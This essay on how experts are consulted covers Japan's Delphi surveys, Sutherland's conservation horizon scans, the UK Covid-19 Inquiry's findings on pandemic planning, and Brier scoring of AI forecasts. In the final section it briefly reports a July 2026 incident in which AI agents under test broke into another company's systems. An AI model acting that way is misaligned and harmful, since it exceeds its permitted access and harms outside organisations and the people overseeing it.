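For example, asking experts again how much the road charge would reduce traffic would not add the hospital's parking problem to the questionnaire. If a group answers set questions well, that is a reason to trust its estimates once somebody has found the right questions.

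### How a second round narrows opinion

*The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) compares the two rounds of Japan's tenth survey, held in September and October 2014, and shows how seeing a summary affects experts. The survey covered 932 topics, with 4,309 respondents in the first round and 1,933 in the second.

Answers about importance and government policy hardly changed, but the median expected date moved two or three years later for around a fifth of the topics. The range of dates narrowed for about half the topics, often to around five years. Of the individual answers about when a technology would become technically possible, 85 per cent stayed the same, 11 per cent moved towards the most common answer and about 5 per cent moved away from it.

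More than half of the first-round respondents did not return, so some of the change could have come from who dropped out. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore also analysed the answers of only those people who had completed both rounds. The range still narrowed for 40 to 50 per cent of topics, which shows that the second round brought opinions together. They did not compare the predicted dates with outcomes, so it is unknown whether the second round made the predictions more accurate.

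Yokoo and Koshiba give an example of how summarising survey answers can discard useful information. In 1986, a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, some respondents had written comments suggesting that such a material might come early. The combined result could not reflect these comments because most experts thought otherwise.

A correct minority is easy to pick out after the discovery. Other respondents had presumably predicted breakthroughs that never came. An organiser couldn't have known in advance which comments to believe, but she could have passed the comments and the reasons behind them to people able to check them.

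The organisers of the tenth survey tried to address this problem by basing their main analysis on the first round, before opinions had narrowed. They also recruited people by sub-field through more than 100 academic societies, to reach specialists closer to each topic. For the eleventh survey, NISTEP again used a second round to bring answers closer together. Yokoo and Koshiba themselves think convergence can be useful for uncertain, emerging subjects, on which even specialists may lack confidence. Seeking convergence is reasonable when a ministry needs an estimate, but the ministry should also keep the first-round answers and comments.

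### Looking for disagreement

The engineer Murray Turoff proposed a different use of repeated rounds in *The Design of a Policy Delphi* (1970). He thought that a decision-maker facing a contested policy needs informed people to set out the options and the best evidence for and against them, not to make the decision for her. The organisers of a policy Delphi therefore try to bring out strong opposing views rather than aim for agreement.

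Participants in a policy Delphi suggest options and rate them, for example by how desirable and feasible they are. The organisers identify the options whose ratings differ most, ask both sides for their reasons, and circulate the reasons without names. Participants can then answer the arguments, add options or change their ratings. This can reveal differences that an average rating would hide. For example, one person may doubt that a plan will work, while another expects it to work but dislikes the result.

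In the battery example, the organisers would ask the engineer who said 2060 for her reasons, then tell the others about the metal shortage. One of them might know of a substitute or realise that the same shortage threatened another product. The group would have learned something even if nobody changed a date. This makes a policy Delphi much more like broad sequential consultation. Researchers have also used one to study AI policy.

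It still requires somebody to choose the policy and the participants, and participants with opposing views don't necessarily know different things. Collecting and summarising reasons also takes much more work than calculating a median, which would be a serious problem with thousands of respondents and 836 topics.

Defenders of ordinary Delphi surveys can reply that an open first round solves the problem of missing questions. Gordon and Helmer used one in 1964. Khodyakov describes an online version of the method, developed at RAND, with an optional "Round 0" in which participants suggest ideas freely before anyone writes the fixed questions. On this view, the criticism applies only to Delphi surveys with closed lists of questions.

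NISTEP has tried something similar outside the main survey. Beginning in December 2020, it asked 1,914 experts in its network to describe in their own words any technology they were watching, partly to prepare for the next list of topics. NISTEP reports that 1,017 people replied, giving 984 descriptions. Three such surveys produced more than 2,300 descriptions, according to Kurogi (2025), a researcher there. From the second survey onwards, NISTEP also asked separately for technologies that might never work but would change a great deal if they did. This lets experts mention ideas they would hesitate to forecast.

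These surveys are an improvement, since a thousand people can name things that a panel of ten would miss. However, NISTEP asks respondents for technologies, so they have less reason to mention side effects. Experts in computer science and other fields submitted many descriptions about AI. Kurogi suggests looking for subjects that experts in several fields are watching, because new technologies often come from work between fields. Like Dick's rule for comparing interviews, this would favour common concerns over something only one person has noticed.

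Participants in an open first round also have not yet heard from one another, so the round would miss a problem like the blocked ambulance lane, which nobody would have named alone. The organisers of any Delphi survey could look for such problems by adding an open question to the second questionnaire about what else the first-round answers bring to mind, as long as someone reads the replies before calculating the median.

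## The yearly search for new threats to wildlife

Every year since 2009, William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues have run a horizon scan for developments that could affect wild species and habitats but that few conservationists know about. They put most of their effort into deciding which developments to list, whereas in Japan's surveys a few small panels write the topics and thousands of experts assess them.

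The idea came partly from a policy pitfall. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006, and the European Union adopted similar measures. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) that conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. They thought someone looking for such problems might have foreseen it.

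### From 96 suggestions to 15

The 2026 scan, run in 2025, shows how a round works. Each of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers put forward two to five issues, drawing on their own research or asking others by email, on social media and in conversation. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues estimate in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* that the panel consulted about 700 people. The panel submitted 96 issues. The organisers set aside six about current funding changes, which were already well known, and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 88.

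Each panellist then privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000, according to how novel each was and how much it might affect biodiversity in the next five to ten years. Scorers tire towards the end of a long list, so the organisers sent the list out in three different orders. They converted the scores to ranks and treated an issue as too well known if more than 55 per cent of the panel had heard of it. Panellists could ask to keep an issue that would otherwise have dropped out, and they saved one this way, leaving 35 in total.

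Before the workshop, each panellist looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted, so about three or four people checked each issue. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* that organisers usually assign an issue to people who are not experts in it, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions. The experts can add what they know during the discussion.

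The panel met in September 2025, with three members joining online. They discussed the issues one by one, and after each discussion every panellist privately scored that issue again. The 15 issues with the highest median ranks made up the published list.

Sutherland, Clout and colleagues described the procedure for the first scan in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*. The basic procedure is still similar, but several details have changed.

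| | First scan (2009) | 2026 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 23 people | 26 people |
| Issues each person could submit | 1 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Candidate issues | 61 | 96 |
| Issues discussed at the workshop | 41 | 35 |
| How the final 15 were chosen | Highest mean score | Highest median rank |

Using the median makes it harder for one enthusiast to push an issue onto the list. It also means that a panellist who knows why an issue is urgent will make almost no difference with her score unless she can persuade the others, which the workshop gives her a chance to do. Bonnie Wintle, who has used the same method to scan biological engineering, says in eLife's *Talking Points* that private scoring helps stop people from deferring to the most senior or charismatic person in the room.

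The 700 people contacted for a scan can suggest issues, but the procedure doesn't include going back to them with what the others said. Participants build on one another's answers mainly at the workshop, which has 26 people. A problem like the blocked ambulance lane could come up there only if panellists happened to know both parts of it.

### What the panel put on the list

One issue for 2026 is the plastic fibre-optic cable that some military drones trail so that the enemy can't jam their signals. Each drone typically trails 5 to 20 kilometres of cable, which operators usually leave where it falls. Sutherland and colleagues cite an estimate that there may be 2,900 kilometres of abandoned cable for each kilometre of the Ukrainian front line, enough to kill birds, wild mammals and livestock. Another issue is the spread of appetite-suppressing drugs. People who take them tend to eat less beef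 and processed food, which need a lot of land to produce, so farmers might eventually clear less land. Researchers have not yet documented any direct change in land use.

The list also includes a possible pitfall in a fund proposed by Brazil, which would pay tropical countries about four dollars a hectare each year for keeping deforestation low. Some definitions of forest include plantations, so the payments might not always protect natural forest.

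The list also includes mirror biomolecules and the danger of mirror bacteria. The panel met nine months after the warning in *Science*, so in this case it was passing on a concern that others had raised. The scan's rules allow this, because an issue only has to be poorly known among conservationists.

### Whether panellists choose what they already know

A panel could easily fill a list with its members' own specialities. The first list included the Indo-Pacific lionfish, a venomous predator spreading through the Caribbean. Its entry cites a paper on lionfish numbers in the Bahamas co-written by panel member Isabelle Côté. It is unclear from the article who proposed the topic.

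However, five of the 15 issues for 2026, including the drone cables and the appetite-suppressing drugs, came from people outside the panel. The article doesn't give the number of outsiders' suggestions among the 96 candidates, so we can't tell whether these were more or less likely to be chosen than panel members' suggestions. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote in 2019 that they had struggled to find people who understood the range of new technologies well. Even so, the 2026 list includes optical computer chips, machine learning on tiny devices and detailed computer simulations of real places.

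If panellists' expertise had little relationship to the topics they chose, that would be mildly encouraging, because it would suggest that consulting other people had taken them beyond their own subjects, or that they could recognise the importance of someone else's. But it would be weak evidence that the search was broad, since people with different specialities may read the same journals and newspapers, and may all prefer issues that a non-specialist can quickly understand.

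Those contacts are still concentrated in a few countries. Nineteen of the 2026 scan's 26 authors give a British affiliation. The organisers report that more than 10 per cent of the people consulted were from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. That could mean as few as about 70 people from all the other countries, which contain most of the world's tropical forest. Experts who work in Britain are unlikely to know what loggers in Borneo have started doing this year, whatever their speciality.

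### What became of the first 15 topics

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the topics from the first scan. They assessed how each had developed in the scientific literature and the news media, and reached these verdicts:

| Verdict after ten years | Topics | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread salience and effects | 5 | 33% |
| Moderate effects | 6 | 40% |
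| Low effects | 1 | 7% |
| Had not emerged | 3 | 20% |

The five most successful topics included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Another topic, a change in the bacteria of estuary mud, did not grow in importance, according to Sutherland and Ockendon. In a bay in Rhode Island, sediments that used to remove nitrogen from the water had begun to add it, and the panel had thought the same might be happening elsewhere.

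This is a respectable result for a list of topics chosen partly because they were obscure. But publications and news stories mostly measure attention. Synthetic meat made the first list because it might reduce the land needed for livestock. A thousand articles about it would show interest in the topic, but not that any pasture had returned to nature. The verdict of "widespread salience and effects" combines attention with actual effects. A topic could do serious damage without attracting many researchers or reporters, and this kind of review would probably rate it too low.

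Eight of the review's nine authors had also written the first scan, and the ninth, Nancy Ockendon, had helped to organise the tenth. They knew the topics well, but they were assessing their own work, and separating "widespread" from "moderate" takes judgement. As with Japan's surveys, other assessors might have reached a different total.

Later summaries are slightly more favorable than the review itself. Sutherland and Ockendon write that almost all the topics had increased in importance, although the review found that four of the 15 had little effect or had not emerged. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, which uses the same general approach, says that five topics had become "major global issues".

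Fifteen topics are also too few to estimate the success rate reliably. Even if every verdict is right, five successes out of 15 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 62 per cent for the long-run rate.

The review also doesn't show how much the panel's scoring contributed. The first scan began with 61 candidates, so 46 didn't make the list. If about 15 of those had also had widespread effects by 2019, the panel would have done no better than choosing topics at random. An independent group could test this by judging all 61 without knowing which ones the panel had chosen. This test would still measure precision, not recall. Wintle told eLife that she had seen little work on what scans had missed and thought such work would be really useful.

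### How new microplastics were in 2009

The first scan looks most impressive for including microplastics. Its entry described how plastic waste breaks up into tiny fragments that spread through sediments and soils. According to the entry, these fragments might poison wildlife through chemicals in the plastic or pollutants that stick to it in the sea, but their impact was still poorly understood.

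Concern about microplastics has since grown much stronger. The review article *Twenty years of microplastic pollution research* reports evidence of harm at several levels of biological organisation. Scientists have also found microplastics in food and drink and throughout the human body, and evidence of negative effects is emerging. Environmental contamination could double by 2040.

Specialists in marine pollution already knew about microplastics and were measuring them when the panel did its scan. Scientists had been using the word since 2004, and the panel's entry cites seven papers published between 2002 and 2009. One appeared in *Science*, and three came out in a single volume of a Royal Society journal in the year of the scan.

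When Sutherland, Allison and colleagues later surveyed representatives of 12 conservation organisations for *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* (2012), only 23 per cent said they had previously heard of microplastic pollution as an issue. Three of the organisations were already working on it. The panel had therefore found an issue that one group of scientists knew well. As with Swanson's fish oil, the facts were in print but had not reached most of the people who could use them.

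Some of the other topics were much less obscure. The same representatives were asked about all 15:

| Topic on the first list | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Moving species to new areas as the climate changes | 92% |
| Burying charcoal to store carbon | 85% |
| Side effects of forest protection on other habitats | 85% |
| Collecting data with mobile phones | 69% |
| Synthetic meat | 46% |
| Microplastic pollution | 23% |
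| Changes in denitrifying bacteria | 15% |

Six of the 15 topics would have failed the rule used in 2026, which excludes most issues that more than 55 per cent of the panel have heard of. The comparison is rough, because these people were not the panel. It still matters for the ten-year review, which counted data collection by mobile phone among the five big successes. Choosing that topic took less foresight, because two-thirds of the panel's colleagues already knew about it. Microplastics are a better example of foresight. Little came of the least-known topic in the table.

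### What conservation bodies did with the list

The 2012 study was mainly a trial of how organisations might use a scan. The 12 organisations included government agencies, a United Nations body and charities such as the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, and most were British. Each rated how much every topic could affect its work and how urgently it planned to respond, on a six-point scale from ignoring the topic to acting now. In 41 per cent of the ratings, the organisation at least recognised a need for research or a new policy.

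Microplastics became the most famous of the topics but produced little immediate response. The median answer was to follow developments without taking action yet. Three organisations gave a higher rating, and three were already involved. Moving species to new areas drew a much stronger response. Five of the 12 organisations were already involved, and 11 intended to be, although the study counted an organisation as intending to be involved if it recognised that somebody should do research, even if it had no plans to do the work itself.

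The organisations then saw one another's ratings and could change their own. Plans to act rose substantially for eight of the 15 topics and hardly changed for the other seven. Sutherland and colleagues present this as a benefit of working together. They may be right, since a bird charity could learn from a marine agency why falling oxygen in the oceans matters. But a group's answers can also converge without improving on average, as in the Swiss estimation experiment. An organisation may raise its rating because it has learned something or because it doesn't want to be the only one doing nothing, and the ratings alone don't show which.

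In a more useful part of the trial, each organisation said what would make it take a topic more seriously. For microplastics, the National Trust named a high impact, real or perceived, on the human food chain, while Fauna & Flora International named evidence of effects on whole populations. Stating such a trigger takes almost no effort, and it lets a small charity set aside most of a long list for now and still know when to return to it. This partly addresses the worry that a consultation will produce more issues than anyone can investigate.

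The ten-year review also found that awareness of most of the topics, and involvement in them, had increased since 2009 across 12 conservation organisations. The scan may have helped, but by 2019 even people unfamiliar with horizon scanning knew about microplastics. Some of the organisations also had links to the scan from the start. David Gibbons of the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and Jörn Scharlemann of the UN's conservation monitoring centre, for example, co-wrote both the first scan and the 2012 trial. Isolating the scan's effect would require comparing these organisations with similar ones that had not seen the list, or comparing the listed topics with the 46 left out.

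A list can also go unused. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* examined a related exercise, in which experts had listed important research questions rather than emerging threats. It found that some questions people considered highly relevant had been the subject of relatively few reviews in the following decade.

The scans are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if they change few decisions. In 2019 Sutherland and Ockendon put the total budget at £9,000 a year and said they often spent less, though this presumably excludes the panellists' working time. Wintle says Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, which helped to pay for the scans, has also used them. She adds that their effect on policy is hard to assess, because many things influence a decision and officials don't always record them.

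### Looking back at the 2016 scan

The organisers now look back each year at the list from ten years earlier, though more briefly than in the 2019 review. In the 2026 scan they discuss six issues from 2016 and describe some development in each. They don't explain why they chose those six or report on the others, so readers can't calculate a success rate from them.

Their account of artificial intelligence also shows how loosely a predicted topic can match what happened. The 2016 entry was about artificial superintelligence. As evidence that it has developed, Sutherland and colleagues note that conservationists now use AI to identify species, analyse sound recordings and make maps. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) likewise reports that AI, once a peripheral concern, has become part of routine monitoring. The panel deserves credit for noticing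 the subject early, but a stricter reviewer might have called this a different development, since a program that recognises a bat's call is far from superintelligence.

Another entry was about rising concentrations of testosterone in rivers and seas. The look back reports that more people take the hormone and that even low concentrations of such chemicals can affect aquatic life, but it doesn't say whether testosterone concentrations in the water have risen.

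In 2016 the panel warned that melting ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. Reviewers who counted only threats that came about would record the warning as a failure, although governments evidently thought the danger worth preventing. The organisers accept that nobody can determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it, so they can't claim the agreement as a success either.

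Future reviews would be easier to trust if the panel recorded, when it published each issue, what would count as its emergence. For testosterone, that could be a specified rise in the concentration measured in a few named rivers. The organisers could adapt the triggers from the 2012 trial, which would give reviewers in 2036 a firmer test than whether a subject had been in the news.

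## British pandemic planning: advice from too few fields

Unlike the threats that the conservation panel looks for, which few conservationists have heard of, pandemics were familiar to British officials. Pandemics had been at the top of the government's risk registers for a decade before 2020. Officials had written and rehearsed plans, and in 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world. But ministers abandoned the main plan almost as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

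Baroness Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation that can compel evidence. In her *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), she concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion. But the documents she collected show that officials had found several of the problems years earlier. Consulting more people might have revealed problems nobody had noticed, but it is less clear that it would have helped with those officials already knew about.

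### A plan for influenza

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. The planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die if no treatment worked. For a population of 67 million, that comes to about 837,500 deaths. They thought they almost certainly could not stop the virus from spreading, so they planned mainly to cope with the deaths.

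The national risk assessment of 2019 also included a disease other than influenza, but on a far smaller scale:

| Scenario in 2019 | Deaths | Other casualties | What planners assumed about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million | No allowance for countermeasures |
| New infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 | Basic contact tracing would contain it |

Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. It was a new disease, but it spread as widely as influenza. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving it. The health department had based its smaller scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003.

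Putting influenza first was reasonable, since experts throughout the Western world considered it the greatest threat of this kind. Officials also believed that a country ready for influenza would be ready for anything. Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that the focus on influenza was a smaller error than planning for the consequences of a pandemic instead of trying to stop it. He had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, so he had a reason to blame the thinking he inherited, but Hallett also found that the planners had neglected prevention.

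### Which questions the advisers were given

Several committees of scientists advised the health department between emergencies, and officials largely decided what the committees discussed. Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG, the committee on new respiratory viruses, said the department neither expected nor explicitly encouraged members to go beyond its requests. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the same committee, said these requests filled the agenda and left no time for the unexpected. Andrew Pollard chaired the committee on vaccines. As far as he knew, the department never asked his committee to consider a pandemic other than influenza, although the members had the expertise.

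Barclay also realised afterwards that she had assumed other groups were discussing the topics hers was not. No group was responsible for checking this. SAGE, which coordinates scientific advice to the government, usually meets only once an emergency has begun.

The advice was also narrow in subject, as Hallett found that the committees offered mainly biomedical advice, with nothing comparable from experts on the economy or society. Oliver Letwin, a senior minister until 2016, thought it would have been absurd for him to overrule scientists. But he told the Inquiry that, in retrospect, he should have wondered about the experts, "Have they asked the right questions?" He thought perhaps only an amateur could do this, because it requires somebody partly outside the system.

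Many witnesses blamed groupthink, in which members of a group tend to think about the same things in the same way. They included David Cameron, the former prime minister, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Hallett agreed that it was part of the explanation. The Cabinet Office, the health department and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all believed that the UK was well prepared and that preparing for influenza was enough. None properly examined in advance how well measures such as quarantine might work. Each of the three devolved governments could have given the UK a second opinion by writing its own pandemic strategy, but all three adopted the one from 2011.

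Two witnesses rejected groupthink as the explanation. One, Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public health structures, said the weaknesses were well known by 2020 and that nobody had acted on the warnings. If so, some people in the system didn't share the consensus but couldn't change it. Groupthink is also a comfortable diagnosis for the people who were in charge, because it spreads the blame. Hallett observes that the word only describes an outcome. She thinks that either nobody had thought about the problems or nobody could persuade enough people to act on them. Wider consultation mainly helps with the first of these failures.

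### Who already knew

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has met so that they can be tested or isolated. The UK could do this for small outbreaks. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, said the agency regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale" and never planned for mass tracing. Officials had to build a national system from scratch during the pandemic.

People outside the advisory circle had known about this weakness for years. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote in 2003 that nobody should assume another SARS outbreak could be controlled. He called for contact tracers, isolation beds and more local laboratories, and warned against relying too heavily on mathematical models. South Korean officials quarantined about 17,000 people during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. They then developed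 a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. An interviewer could have asked Mortimer or the South Korean officials what Britain lacked. In September 2020 the health department concluded that understanding the Asian response earlier would have helped it.

It is harder to say whether mass tracing would have stopped Covid-19 in Britain. Unlike SARS, Covid-19 caused widespread infection without symptoms, which makes contacts harder to find in time. South Korea and Taiwan limited the early spread, but Taiwan, for example, also restricted travel and required people to quarantine. Consultation would have given ministers another option to examine and cost, though that option might not have worked.

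Planners also neglected the needs of vulnerable people. Government guidance counted children, pregnant women and people with mobility or mental health problems as vulnerable. Michael Adamson, the head of the British Red Cross, told the Inquiry that planners paid too much attention to medical conditions and too little to people's social and economic circumstances. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, who study health inequalities, looked at documents from 12 exercises and found no mention of vulnerable people's particular needs. Planners could easily have consulted charities and researchers like these. Hallett found that the Cabinet Office had not even used the expertise in its own department.

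The effects of a lockdown on schools would have been harder to discover. Under the 2011 strategy, the government would have encouraged healthy people to carry on as normal. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, said nobody thought a lockdown was possible until China imposed one in 2020. A head teacher could have explained what months at home would do to her pupils, but she had no reason to bring it up if she had never heard of such a policy. As with the blocked ambulance lane, somebody else first had to realise that a government might order everyone home.

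Ministers had come closer to the idea than Osborne suggested. In February 2017 a committee of the National Security Council agreed to consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Neither appeared in the work plan of the board that officials then set up. The plan did mention education, but as a sector whose staff might be absent during a pandemic. If someone had told a head teacher that people might be encouraged to stay at home, she would very likely have asked what would happen to the pupils.

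### What Exercise Alice found

In February 2016 Public Health England held a one-day table-top exercise, called Alice, on a large outbreak of MERS in England. In the scenario (Public Health England, 2023), patients arrived at busy emergency departments with flu-like symptoms, and staff suspected MERS only after analysing where the patients had travelled. Two patients had already been to a large gathering at a London mosque. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts.

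The participants asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak. They discussed whether to isolate people by law or by persuasion, and whether hotels could house them. Their list of actions, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), included exploring Britain's capability for contact tracing and quarantine, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation, including for contacts without symptoms. People from the health agencies had therefore identified some of the main questions of 2020 four years early, without broad consultation.

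The health department did not assign the 12 actions to anyone. It partly carried out some of them, but never completed the South Korean paper or the planning for quarantine. Separately, it had begun to study quarantine methods in East Asia, but it paused the work while it reviewed its priorities and had not resumed it by 2020. Local councils took no part in Alice, and their association did not learn of the exercise until autumn 2022. Ministers received routine updates on preparedness, but according to the government's records, none had a copy of the Alice report until December 2020, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act.

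A much larger exercise, Cygnus, followed in October 2016. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, so they could not practise stopping the virus early. They concluded that the UK's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, work on 14 of these was still incomplete. The board responsible for following them up did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were also preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

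Exercise Alice dealt with a limited coronavirus outbreak, and Exercise Cygnus dealt with an influenza pandemic. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. The two exercise reports belonged to the same small group of organisations, unlike the medical articles that Swanson connected.

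| Pitfall | What government had found before 2020 | What mainly went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity for tracing and quarantine | The need for both in a coronavirus outbreak | Officials didn't finish the work or extend it to a pandemic |
| Neglect of vulnerable people | The need for a clearer definition, noted by the pandemic board in 2018 | Planners consulted too few people and didn't follow up what they had noticed |
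| Harm to schoolchildren from a lockdown | The possibility of asking people to stay at home, but apparently not what it would do to pupils | Nobody explored the consequences |

Broad consultation helps most with the pitfall in the last row. For the pitfall in the first row, interviews would mostly have repeated what officials had already written down. They could even have made matters worse by adding work for a department that had already left dozens of actions unfinished.

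On the other hand, people who know about a warning can ask whether anyone has acted on it. Mark Lloyd, who heads the councils' association, said that councils would have planned differently if they had known quarantine might be needed. He said this in 2023, with hindsight, but councils that knew could at least have asked who was working on the 12 actions. Hallett also suggests that secrecy contributed to the inaction, since publishing the results might have prompted other people to comment.

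### In defence of the advisers

Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired NERVTAG before Horby, thought a government committee should answer only the questions it was asked, and he wanted departments to write better ones. His view has some merit, since a department with limited staff needs answers to its immediate questions, but officials can't ask for advice on a danger they haven't thought of.

Whitty proposed that advisers spend about 80 per cent of their time on what the government has asked and 20 per cent on what it hasn't. Hallett agreed that they need this freedom. It would probably help virologists notice neglected viruses, but it would do less to prompt planning for schools, because Whitty said he would be very surprised if a scientific committee raised something as drastic as a lockdown between emergencies without a request from a senior politician.

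Wide consultation also takes time, which a government doesn't have once people are dying. Whitty thought that giving ministers several competing scientific views during an emergency would be unhelpful. That may be right for March 2020, but the government had had almost 17 years since the SARS epidemic to consult more widely, and it hadn't revised its strategy for eight. Katharine Hammond, who directed the government's civil contingencies staff, said her team didn't realistically have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios, an objection that applies outside emergencies too. Talking to a few head teachers and charity managers would have taken little work, but planning for everything they raised could have taken a great deal.

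Hindsight makes the omissions look more obvious than they were. Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, expert witnesses on disease surveillance, said it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed. Her staff identified more than 18,000 relevant documents and could read them knowing what had happened, whereas officials in 2016 had the same warnings mixed in with many about other dangers.

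However, some of the evidence predates the pandemic. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials were inconsistent in using the national risk assessment to decide how to prevent emergencies. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014. In 2018 the World Health Organization's research priorities included coronaviruses and "Disease X", a disease nobody had yet identified. Both warnings were reasons to plan for more than influenza, although neither predicted Covid-19.

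### Red teams and changes since the pandemic

Hallett recommended that all four governments regularly use red teams, groups of outsiders who challenge plans and the advice behind them. A red team normally includes some experts on the subject and some people who know little about it but are good at critical thinking. They test assumptions, consider how a plan would look to the people it affects, and ask how it might fail. Since they don't work for the organisation whose plans they review, they have less to fear from annoying its managers.

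The Ministry of Defence published guidance on red teams in 2010, and a review led by the government's chief scientific adviser recommended them in 2011 for unlikely risks with severe effects. Groups with some features of red teams helped to prepare the national risk assessments between 2014 and 2019, but the focus on influenza remained. According to evidence Hallett heard, members of one such group, on behavioural science, had little say in what they examined. A red team with a narrow brief could fail for the same reason as the scientific committees. Hallett's report bases its case for red teams on argument and the support of many witnesses, and doesn't compare plans that had been through one with plans that hadn't.

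A red team usually starts with a plan and looks for faults in it, so it would have been well suited to noticing that nobody was responsible for the actions from Exercise Alice. But a few clever critics may not know what a care-home manager knows, so they would do better to interview people like her before writing their critique.

Officials added more general pandemic scenarios and guidance on vulnerable groups to the 2022 risk assessment. In December 2023 the government announced a programme to bring outside experts into risk assessment. Hallett called the programme too narrow because it left out strategy, planning and the advice given to ministers.

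Her second report, published in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, she summed up the response as "too little, too late". The report's summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), praises SAGE for high-quality advice at extreme speed. But SAGE had no systematic way to ensure a wide enough range of expertise. It found people through existing networks, much as an interviewer does when she asks each expert to suggest the next, and it relied on those who could take time away from their normal jobs. The Inquiry now wants SAGE to recruit experts openly, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). Open recruitment could reach good scientists whom nobody on the committee knows, but a head teacher is unlikely to apply to a scientific committee unless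 someone tells her that it needs her knowledge.

The UK Government (2026) published its response to the second report on 25 March 2026, acknowledging that there were many lessons to learn from mistakes and failures as well as successes. It had held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Hallett had recommended an exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months and an action plan within six, stating which body will take each step. The participants in Exercise Alice produced a sensible list of actions without saying which body would carry out each one, so the most useful things to look for after Pegasus are a named body for each action and a later record of whether the work was done.

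## Asking experts about AI: forecasts and scenarios compared

The scientists who advised Britain on pandemics mostly answered the questions officials gave them, and forecasters work under much the same limit. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of experts about artificial intelligence (AI), some for probabilities on fixed questions and others for help with scenarios, lists of risks or policy options. AI has changed so quickly that it is already possible to check some of the answers. An incident in July 2026, when AI agents under test at one company broke into another company's systems, allows a more direct comparison of the two approaches.

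### How to score a probability

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(*p* − *o*)².

A forecaster's score is the average over all her questions, and lower is better. Suppose one of the council's forecasters answered three questions about the road charge.

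| Question | Her forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will traffic fall by at least 15 per cent? | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Will the department store leave the centre? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Will a court suspend the charge? | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

Her average is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Her one confident mistake outweighed her two good forecasts.

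The score also gives her a reason to report what she believes. If she thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, it is 0.30, and if she hedges and says 50 per cent, it is 0.25. Her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when she reports 70 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and runs large surveys, introduced an easier-to-read version of the scoring scale in March 2026. Perfect foresight scores 100 per cent and always guessing 50 per cent scores 50, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The change doesn't affect rankings.

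### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 and had 169 participants. Its 172 questions covered threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some participants were experts on one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four stages of forecasting and discussion they went through. The organisers wanted accurate forecasts and explanations good enough to improve other people's forecasts.

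Earlier that year, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that tournaments were poorly suited to this subject, because forecasters find out only slowly whether they were right and short-term events that can stand in for distant catastrophes are hard to find. In the report's subtitle, they called for better questions as well as better forecasts.

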